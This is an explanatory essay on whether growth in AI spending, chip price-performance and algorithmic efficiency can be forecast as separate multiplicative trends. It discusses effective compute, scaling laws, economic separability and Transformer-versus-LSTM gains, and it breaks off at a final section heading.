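# Whether hardware, spending and algorithmic gains in AI can be forecast as separate trends

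## How trend models combine hardware, spending and algorithms

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from three trends: developers spend more on training every year, each dollar buys more computation, and researchers find methods that reach the same result with less computation. Forecasters commonly write these trends as yearly growth rates and multiply them to get growth in effective compute, which they use to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. The method assumes that each rate would stay the same if the other two changed, and a good deal of evidence now bears on whether that is true.

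### The basic quantities

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these trends, estimates that xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers also run many smaller jobs to test ideas, and the compute for these, called experiment compute, is not counted in training compute.

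Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the same institute, gives the example of an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. Each dollar therefore buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP for every year the chip runs.

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts with a stage called pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on unseen text after that stage, and lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, often of the form

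loss = L₀ + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to their results. If a is 0.05, say, then ten times the compute removes about 11% of whatever loss remains above the floor. That sounds meagre, and it is why developers think in factors of ten.

Algorithmic progress is any change in method or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data along with better algorithms and training techniques. Some measurements leave out gains from better data, which is an important difference.

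Much of the evidence concerns a few model designs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. Each step depends on the one before it, so much of the work on a text cannot run in parallel. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares the pieces of a passage with one another directly and can process them all at once during training. Nearly all of today's large language models are based on it. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. This saves FLOP because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one piece.

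### The product and its logarithms

Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 10²³. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is ten, because the old method (the reference algorithm) needs ten times as much compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor such as this gain. A developer who uses 10²³ FLOP with the new method therefore has 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method.

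Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains algorithmic gains with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left. In the simplest version of the graph, the new curve runs parallel to the old one, so the gain is tenfold at every compute budget. Ho calls this version oversimplified, but most forecasts have relied on it.

Training compute is itself a product, of the money a developer spends and the FLOP each dollar buys. Putting the pieces together gives

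effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

and, after taking logarithms,

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(algorithmic efficiency).

Most of the method's appeal is that the trends can be added on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year is a straight line on that scale, and adding straight lines gives another straight line whose slope is the sum of the separate slopes. A forecaster can therefore take the chip trend from people who study chips, the spending trend from company accounts and the algorithmic trend from machine-learning papers, and add them. Revising one estimate doesn't change the others.

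In an example with round numbers, spending triples each year, chip price-performance rises by a factor of 1.4, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6 times a year. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, the slopes are 0.48, 0.15 and 0.48, which add up to 1.1 a year. Over four years the total is 4.4, or growth of about 25,000 times. Spending and algorithms each contribute a factor of 81 over that period, and chip price-performance contributes a factor of less than four.

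Small errors in a yearly rate compound quickly, though. If algorithms double each year instead of tripling, the four-year total drops from 25,000 to about 5,000.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's figures, with training compute shown as a check on the two factors above it, are these:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 6.6 months | none stated |
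| Chip price-performance, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36× to 1.66× (90%) |
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 4× to 6× (90%) |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2025 figure | 3× | 7.6 months | none stated |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho's estimate of February 2026 | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The cost and compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. Multiplying the growth in cost (3.5) by the chip trend (1.49) gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. This match is a little lucky, because the chip trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020, and cost estimates have changed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) put the growth in training costs at 2.4 times a year since 2016, which with the same chip trend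 would give compute growth of only 3.6 times a year.

"Spending" also needs a definition before it can be multiplied by other factors. Cottier and colleagues use the amortised cost of a training run, which counts hardware only in proportion to the share of its life that the run uses. A longer run costs more, so this measure already accounts for longer training. A forecaster who instead counts chip purchases needs a separate factor for how long the chips are used to train one model. The amortised cost also includes staff, networking and energy, which don't perform any FLOP. Including them doesn't distort growth rates as long as chips remain roughly the same share of the total cost.

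Company budgets are broader still, because they cover experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A careless forecaster could use either figure as the growth rate for "spending".

Chip price-performance has improved unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets and weights each operation by its number of bits. A chip that performs twice as many operations by halving their precision therefore shows no gain, although its FLOP per dollar would double at the same price.

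These problems are all modest compared with the uncertainty in the algorithmic factor. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that new training techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two further estimates of about three and four times. Ho's tenfold guess is higher partly because it covers post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Ho adds that the number might change from day to day. With the cost and chip trends from the table, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year on the 3× figure and 52-fold on Ho's central guess. Across Ho's interval, it grows between 10-fold and 260-fold a year.

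### A short history of effective compute

The practice of multiplying these trends together goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Working at OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

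"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" combines growth in training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000 times between 2012 and 2018, and algorithmic efficiency grew 25 times over the same period. The paper multiplies the two to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million times. Effective compute here means the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that."

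Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and wrote only that the trends are "somehow multiplicative." Their caution was sensible, because they had measured the factor of 25 at AlexNet's level of performance, an easy target by 2018, and applied it to the largest training runs in the world. They thought 25 was probably too low for those runs, pointing to a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years. They also wrote that rising investment in AI had probably been important in sustaining algorithmic progress, which links spending and algorithms, two of the trends they multiplied.

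*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on the same product. The draft report estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with biology such as the computation in a human brain, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* summarises it, the answer depends on independent guesses about hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Cotra took the algorithmic rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown but slowed it to a halving of required compute every two to three years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet but not for a system that nobody has built.

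That adjustment went the wrong way. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports a comparison by John Crox in which Cotra's spending and chip trends were close to what happened, while algorithms improved by about 200% a year against an expected 30%. Alexander counts this in the method's favour, with some justification, because the structure held up and replacing the one bad input brought the forecast into line with current opinion. The example shows why separate factors are useful to a forecaster. It is weaker evidence that the factors are separate in reality, since correcting the algorithmic rate after the fact also corrects for any effect spending had on it.

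Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept effective compute as the measure of progress and added a feedback loop. As AI systems take over tasks in hardware and software research, they speed up both, so effective compute drives the growth of two of its own factors. Davidson did not derive investment from firms' expected profits, which he called a significant weakness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024) brought the arithmetic to a much larger audience as "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. It estimates that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each add about half an order of magnitude a year, and it allows for further gains from giving models tools and time to reason. Aschenbrenner extends these trends side by side until AI can do AI research, after which he expects automated researchers to speed up algorithmic progress.

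*GATE*, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, goes furthest in turning the inputs into outcomes. Write H for the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and A for algorithmic efficiency. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(H × A), which is the familiar product seen from the side of price. Neither H nor A follows a preset trend, however. Each grows according to an equation of the form

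growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is spending on algorithmic research, λ sets the returns to that spending, and a positive φ means that further gains get harder as A rises. Hardware has its own equation of the same shape, with its own research budget. Growth in both slows down near a ceiling that the user sets.

In *GATE*, the money for AI comes from the simulated economy. A hypothetical planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, choosing the split that maximizes consumption over time. More capable AI raises output, which funds more chips and research. Expanding the chip stock quickly runs into supply chain bottlenecks, and the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed, so a dollar buys less when everybody is spending at once.

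Effective compute builds up as a stock:

change in effective compute = (growth rate of A) × C − δ × C + I × H × A

Here C is the existing stock of effective compute, δ is the share of it that wears out or becomes obsolete each year (around 30%), and I is investment in new chips. Unlike the simple product, this equation distinguishes better algorithms, which improve every chip already in the data centre, from better chip designs, which improve only the chips a company has yet to buy. If A triples, the existing stock immediately provides three times as much effective compute, whereas a 1.4-fold rise in H leaves that stock unchanged.

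The factors in *GATE* affect one another through money. In its equation for algorithms, progress depends on the current level of algorithms and the research budget, but not on the size of the training run or the kind of chip used. Two forecasts with the same research spending therefore get the same algorithmic progress, even if the largest model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in one and 10³⁰ in the other.

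### Epoch AI's caveats, and its reason for keeping the concept

An appendix to Epoch AI's *GATE* lists features of algorithmic progress that a single number cannot capture. The most direct is that a gain may be larger or smaller at different scales. The appendix gives a hypothetical innovation that halves the compute needed for a model with 10⁵ parameters and cuts it tenfold for one with 10¹⁵, and a real case in which the older LSTM still beats the Transformer on some tasks. If gains vary with scale, the algorithmic term in the product has no fixed value until the size of the training run is specified, and that size depends on the other two terms, hardware and spending.

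Another caveat is that extra chips cannot speed up every part of training. Developers can spread much of the work across thousands of chips, but the model's updates have to happen one after another. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who find that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The lower end of that range is only 20 times the estimate for Grok 4, or less than two years of growth at the current rate. Past such a limit, a dollar would still buy the same nominal number of FLOP, but fewer of them would be useful for training.

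Effective compute also treats new abilities and more efficient versions of existing ones as the same kind of progress. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can reproduce existing abilities with a fraction of the compute but does much less to extend what the best models can do. A forecaster who measures how fast the compute needed for existing abilities is falling, and applies that rate to the frontier, may badly misjudge when new abilities will arrive. Epoch AI accepts that thresholds for automation could arrive earlier or later than it predicts with a single index. It adds that the model has no separate input for data, so its timelines could be too optimistic if good data runs short.

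The reasons for keeping the concept of effective compute are partly practical. Nobody yet understands how efficiency gains relate to breakthroughs in capability well enough to model them separately, and a forecast that ignored algorithms altogether would be worse. Epoch AI also argues that few quantities predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software, and that AI companies use the concept in their own planning. It cites Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, under which effective compute determined when a model needed new safety tests. That is decent evidence that effective compute works for comparing one model with the next, where training compute may differ by a factor of about four, but a four-year forecast needs the measure to stay accurate over a factor of 25,000.

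## What it would mean for the three factors to be separable

Spending, chips and algorithms are separable if a forecaster can measure the effect of each one alone and then multiply the results without error. This combines four claims. The first, bookkeeping, is that training compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar, which is true by definition. The second, functional form, is that a model's performance depends only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. The third, causal independence, is that a change in one trend does not affect the others. The fourth, independent errors, is that being wrong about one factor gives a forecaster no reason to revise the others. Any of the last three can fail while the rest hold, and forecasters seldom state which ones they need.

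### Bookkeeping

Training compute (C) equals spending (S) times FLOP per dollar (P), because P is C divided by S. This is true by definition, provided S and P cover the same purchases over the same period.

Filling in the numbers is harder. To convert OpenAI's research and training budget into FLOP, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had to guess which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them. A bad guess about prices gives a bad estimate of compute, but the identity still holds.

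The choice of factors is also partly a matter of convenience. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* splits effective compute in two alternative ways, either into compute and an efficiency factor or into hardware resources and a different efficiency factor. It doesn't rank them, though the hardware split suits questions about progress under a fixed budget or a chip shortage.

A forecaster can't tell from the identity C = S × P whether a change in one factor causes a change in another. Suppose developers all rush to buy chips and prices rise by 50%. Spending (S) goes up, compute per dollar (P) falls by a third, and the identity still holds. A forecaster who raised S but left P unchanged would overestimate compute by 50%, even with correct arithmetic.

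### Functional form

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. The claim is that

performance = F(A × C)

where F is a fixed function that rises with its input. Everything here turns on what A may depend on. It may change from year to year as methods improve, but it must not change with C. Without that restriction the formula would be empty, since a forecaster could fit any results at all by picking a new A for each level of compute.

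*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), defined so that the new method trained on C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method trained on C FLOP. This gives an exact test of the functional form claim, which holds if, for any two methods, f(C) does not change with C. Such a gain is scale-invariant, and the new method's curve runs parallel to the old one's, as in the simplest version of Ho's graph.

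Scaling laws show when this happens. If loss = L₀ + k × C^(−a), and a new method lowers k without changing L₀ or a, the old method needs (k_old / k_new)^(1/a) times as much compute to reach the same loss, which is a constant. If the new method also raises the exponent from a to a′, the gain is proportional to C^(a′/a − 1), where C is the compute the new method uses. For example, if a is 0.05 and a′ is 0.075, the gain grows as the square root of compute, so a training run 100 times larger gets ten times the gain, and no single value of A describes the method.

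The same problem comes up with benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and its main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that new methods raise this line without changing its slope. An appendix considers what happens if the slope does change. If the new line crosses the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and is 25% steeper, the new method has no advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it matches the old method with ten times the compute at 10²⁴ and 100 times the compute at 10²⁸. Finding out whether the slope has changed requires direct comparisons at fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which the appendix leaves to future work.

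In practice, some methods seem to help about equally at every scale, while the benefit of others depends on scale. Whitfill and colleagues find roughly parallel lines when they plot ability at software tasks against compute for two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) reports methods that hurt small models but did better as the models grew.

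Functional form can fail even when the other two conditions hold. Suppose a university mathematician publishes a method with a steeper scaling curve, on a date unrelated to what AI companies spend. The publication doesn't affect chip prices, and a forecaster who guessed the wrong date has no reason to rethink the spending trend. Causal independence and independent errors therefore both hold, as long as "algorithms" means the list of methods people know. Functional form fails because the new method's gain depends on the size of the training run.

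*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of algorithmic progress that is limited by compute. Capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, until A reaches T. After that, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T². With compute fixed at 1,000 units, researchers who start from A = 1 can improve capability by a factor of at most 1,000. The formula isn't meant to be realistic, but it shows that algorithmic progress can look independent of compute for years simply because A has stayed below T.

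### Separability in economics

Economists needed a similar idea in the 1940s to know whether they could replace a long list of inputs, such as every machine in a factory, with a single index like "capital". Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, credit the concept to Masazo Sono in 1945 and Wassily Leontief (1947), in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, who reached it independently.

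*Separability* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 2018) defines two inputs as separable from a third if the rate at which one can replace the other does not depend on the third. Goldman and Uzawa proved in 1964 that this happens exactly when the inputs in each group affect the result only through one combined number for that group. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) restates the theorem. Spending (S) and FLOP per dollar (P) are separable from the training method if all FLOPs are interchangeable. Doubling P then makes up for halving S whichever method the developer uses, so a forecaster can replace both with total compute (C).

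Passing this test is of limited use to a forecaster, because the definition doesn't specify how C combines with algorithms. A method that changes the scaling exponent can still satisfy it. Blackorby and colleagues point out that separability in this sense is much weaker than additive separability, in which each input contributes its own term to a sum. Multiplying the three AI trends requires additive separability, because performance has to depend on the sum of the logarithms of S, P and A.

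Effective compute also has a close relative in the theory of economic growth. Write Q for output and X and Y for two inputs, say machines and labour. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, discusses theories in which technology acts as a multiplier on each input:

Q = F(m × X, n × Y)

Here m and n rise as technology improves. If m rises by 5%, one machine does what 1.05 machines did before. Economists call this factor-augmenting technical change, and effective compute works the same way, with compute as the input and A as the multiplier. In principle a new technology could change F itself in any way, so Solow calls the multiplier form "a genuine specialization". For example, it can't represent a change in the exponents of a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Effective compute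 has trouble representing a change in the exponent of a scaling law for the same reason.

Solow accepted the loss of generality because the multipliers gave economists something definite to estimate, which is a decent argument for effective compute too. He also warned against reading too much into the multipliers' labels, because an improvement specific to one input can appear in the multiplier of the other. Suppose a new chip has faster memory but performs the same number of FLOP per dollar, and the extra speed lets developers use a training method that was too slow before. Performance per FLOP improves, and a statistician who sees only FLOP and results will attribute the improvement to algorithms.

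Gains within the algorithmic factor don't always multiply, either. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from a series of improvements on small models, changing one component at a time. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM they started from. A forecaster who estimates A by multiplying published gains therefore risks counting some of the benefit twice, though measuring A for whole models avoids this.

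### Causal independence

Functional form concerns what happens when a developer uses a known method on a larger or smaller budget, while causal independence concerns which methods, prices and budgets there will be. The factors are causally independent if each of A, S and P would follow the same path over the coming years whatever happened to the other two.

The model in Whitfill and colleagues separates the two claims neatly. It keeps performance = F(A × C), so every method has the same gain at every scale. But it makes A the output of research, with

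yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute. The shape is that of *GATE*'s equation for algorithms, with E in place of research spending and β in place of φ. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E (both measured on a logarithmic scale).

In this model, a compute slowdown lowers two growth rates, whereas a forecaster using the simple product would lower only one. If total research and training compute grows half as fast, so does A, and overall progress is half as fast. The model assumes that compute is the only input limiting research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose numbers keep growing at their old rate, progress slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

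Causal independence can fail even when the conditions on functional form and independent errors both hold. Suppose a treaty fixes the compute that developers may use in each of the next ten years, for experiments as well as training. Everybody knows the figures, so a forecaster can't be wrong about them. Any error in the algorithmic forecast then comes from chance in research and carries no information about the other factors. Causal independence still fails, because a treaty that allowed more compute would have produced better algorithms.

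Growth economists made the same simplification long before AI forecasters did. The theories of invention that Solow reviewed in 1967 included an economy's choice of which kind of technical progress to pursue, but not the resources that research used.

One can also reply to the extreme example in which capability stops at T². *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because developers kept making the runs larger. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might have looked for methods that do more with small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is a good reason to expect algorithms to keep improving if compute stalls, but it doesn't justify the simple product. If researchers choose what to work on according to how much compute they expect, the path of A depends on the path of C.

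### Independent errors

This claim holds exactly when learning the true value of one factor would not change the forecaster's probabilities for the others. Because it depends on what the forecaster knows, it can fail even if no factor affects another.

Two factors can have no causal effect on each other and still have correlated forecast errors if they share a cause. Suppose that algorithmic progress depends on how many researchers companies employ and not on compute, and that investors fund both chips and salaries according to their confidence in AI. A tax on chips would reduce compute without affecting algorithms, so the two are causally independent. But a forecaster who learns that chip spending has fallen short of expectations should suspect that investors are losing confidence, and should lower the algorithmic forecast too. Whitfill and colleagues think a link like this is plausible,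 since one investment process drives both compute and hiring. When both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the combined error is larger, so a forecaster who assumes the errors are independent will give too narrow a range.

Errors in measuring compute can cause opposite errors in estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers can't usually observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the improvement in performance that more compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Suppose models have improved as much as a 12-fold increase in effective compute would imply. A forecaster who believes compute grew fourfold concludes that algorithms improved threefold. If compute actually grew threefold, the algorithmic figure should have been fourfold.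 These two errors cancel when the factors are multiplied, so treating them as independent gives too wide a range for effective compute.

### A world where algorithms follow compute

In a hypothetical world, algorithmic efficiency is always the square root of training compute, A = √C. Compute grows fourfold a year for many years, so A doubles each year and effective compute grows eightfold a year.

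Researchers in this world plot algorithmic efficiency against the date and get a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale. They correctly report that efficiency doubles every year. Their forecasting formula multiplies fourfold growth from compute by twofold growth from algorithms, and it fits all the historical data exactly.

Then funding tightens, and compute grows only twofold a year. The forecasters update the compute factor, leave the algorithmic factor at two, and predict that effective compute will grow fourfold a year. But algorithmic progress, A, now multiplies effective compute by only √2 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.83. After four years it has grown 64-fold, a quarter of the 256-fold growth they forecast.

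| Compute growth per year | Forecast growth in effective compute per year | True growth per year | Forecast over four years | Truth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 16× | 22.6× | 65,536× | 262,144× |
| 4× (the old trend) | 8× | 8× | 4,096× | 4,096× |
| 2× | 4× | 2.83× | 256× | 64× |
| 1× (frozen) | 2× | 1× | 16× | 1× |

If compute is frozen, the formula still predicts that effective compute will double every year, when it actually doesn't grow at all. Real models of progress also assume that effective compute can keep growing while compute is frozen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law in which effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the actual number of parameters and amount of data stay fixed. That is a sensible way to summarise a period in which both were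 rising quickly, but the period provides little evidence about whether the law would hold in a year when neither rises.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. If compute growth speeds up to eightfold a year, the forecast is too low by a factor of four after four years. Forecasters always err toward the rate of algorithmic progress they are used to.

A defender of the formula could add that its error is serious only when the change in growth is large or the forecast is long. If compute growth slips from 4 to 3.5 times a year, the formula gives sevenfold annual growth when the true figure is 6.5-fold. After four years the forecast is about 30% too high, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate of algorithmic progress.

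A = √C has two different explanations, and the historical record is consistent with both. In one, somebody long ago invented a single method with a scaling exponent one and a half times that of the reference algorithm, and nobody has invented anything since. Efficiency appears to rise every year because training runs get larger and the method's advantage grows with scale, so functional form fails. In the other, companies increase experiment compute in step with training compute and keep finding new methods through those experiments. These methods work equally well at every scale, so functional form holds but causal independence fails.

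The two stories imply different results for anyone with a smaller budget. Say the largest company trains on 10,000 units of compute, so its A is √10,000 = 100, while a university trains on 100 units. If new methods work equally well at every scale, the university can copy the company's methods and get 100 × 100 = 10,000 units of effective compute. If the gain depends on the size of the run, the university's A is only √100 = 10, and it gets 100 × 10 = 1,000 units.

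The two cases also differ in how suddenly a compute freeze would affect efficiency gains. Where efficiency depends on the size of the training run, it stops improving at once. Where it depends on research, companies can keep running experiments on the compute they have, and A = √C holds only while compute keeps growing steadily. In the research equation used by Whitfill and colleagues, setting β to 1 and λ to 0.5 reproduces the doubling of A each year while compute grows fourfold. If compute then freezes, A rises 3.8-fold over the next four years, with the percentage gain shrinking each year, compared with the 16-fold rise that the simple product predicts.

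### Continuing a path and changing it

The product of the three factors can summarize past growth well but still predict poorly if the factors follow a different path. The forecasters in the artificial world misunderstand where algorithmic progress comes from, but this doesn't affect their forecasts while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, because the trends they measured already reflect any links between the factors.

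The best defence of simply multiplying the growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms is that it is enough for many forecasts. Someone forecasting AI two years ahead, who expects companies to keep increasing compute as before, can do this without knowing how the factors affect one another. Modelling those effects would mean estimating more numbers, most of them badly, and would give much the same answer.

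The defence weakens as forecasts get longer, because budgets can't grow several-fold a year forever. Whitfill and colleagues plot OpenAI's projections of its compute, in which growth stays near its historical rate only until about 2028. The defence doesn't apply to questions about departures from the trend, such as what would happen if governments capped training compute, export controls cut off a country's chips or investors lost interest. A forecaster who answers by lowering the spending rate and leaving the algorithmic rate alone has assumed causal independence. Users of Cotra's biological anchors model make the same assumption whenever they change one input and hold the others fixed.

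Other uses of the forecasts depend on different claims. Applying an efficiency gain from the largest models to a developer with a thousandth of the compute depends on the functional form, even if every trend continues exactly as before. Combining separate ranges for each factor into one forecast range depends on their errors being independent. Making a single central estimate for the largest training runs, if they stay on their current path, requires the fewest assumptions.

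A good fit to the past is weak evidence for any of these, since the fit in the artificial world was perfect even though the factors weren't separable at all. Compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together every year in that world, so its record contains no case of one moving without the other. Researchers can create such cases by training old and new methods at several levels of compute, then check whether the gain from the new methods stays the same.

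## Whether algorithmic gains grow with training scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training scale, but most later refinements to the Transformer help about equally at every scale researchers have tested. A few methods help less as models grow.

### How a steeper curve produces a growing gain

Call the part of a model's loss above the floor its excess loss. Suppose excess loss is a × C^(−α) for an old method and b × C^(−β) for a new one, where C is training compute. A developer trains a model on C FLOP with the new method. To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute C_old that satisfies

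a × C_old^(−α) = b × C^(−β).

Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

When β is larger than α, the curves cross at the budget where this gain equals one. Below that budget the new method is worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tests only small models may reject it.

With β = 1.3α, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so ten times more compute doubles it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.3, or about 1.5, each year. A statistician who compared each year's models with the old method would report steady algorithmic progress of about 50% a year, or about 70-fold over a decade, even though nobody had discovered anything since the new method appeared.

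The difference in slope between the two methods is easy to miss. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.065, ten times more compute removes 11% of the excess loss under the old method and 14% under the new one. In every study below, a small error in measured loss becomes a large error in the gain, because converting a ratio of losses into a ratio of compute means raising it to the power 1/α, which is 20 in this example.

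### The Transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs using very small language models. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a public collection of web text. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. One set of Transformers had today's standard refinements, and a "retro" set had four of them reversed to approximate the 2017 design. The team then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

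The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The modern Transformer's exponent is 1.39 times the LSTM's, so its gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Excess loss of 3.4 (about 10¹⁵ FLOP for the Transformer) | 7.9× |
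| Excess loss of 2.5 (about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP) | 29× |
| Compute levels of 2017, extrapolated | 77× |
| Compute levels of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), extrapolated | 352× |

The 352 is for a retro Transformer whose developer splits compute between model size and data by a 2020 rule that turned out to be wrong. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their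 rule is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's fitted formula is correct and calculate how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. The gain from switching rules is a factor of almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. The network stays the same, and the gain grows only because Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of the compute at larger scales. The calculation involves no new training runs, and it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then Chinchilla's. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

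The remaining gains are small. Tested one at a time, a newer activation function makes training 1.17 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44 times, and moving a normalisation step 1.87 times, while the learning-rate schedule makes a difference of less than 5%. Reversing four refinements at once reduces efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues describe these gains as scale-invariant, which is approximately right, but exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, taken at face value, mean that the combined advantage of the four refinements grows by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute.

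At 2023 compute levels, the move to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, rebalancing 3.7, and everything else about 2.6, including a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models that the team took from the literature. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and rebalancing for 16%, so 88% of the progress depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

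Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, 6.5 times the 3,360-fold figure. The difference could come from better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which the smaller figure excludes, from many small innovations, or from a slightly wrong exponent.

### How far the lines stretch

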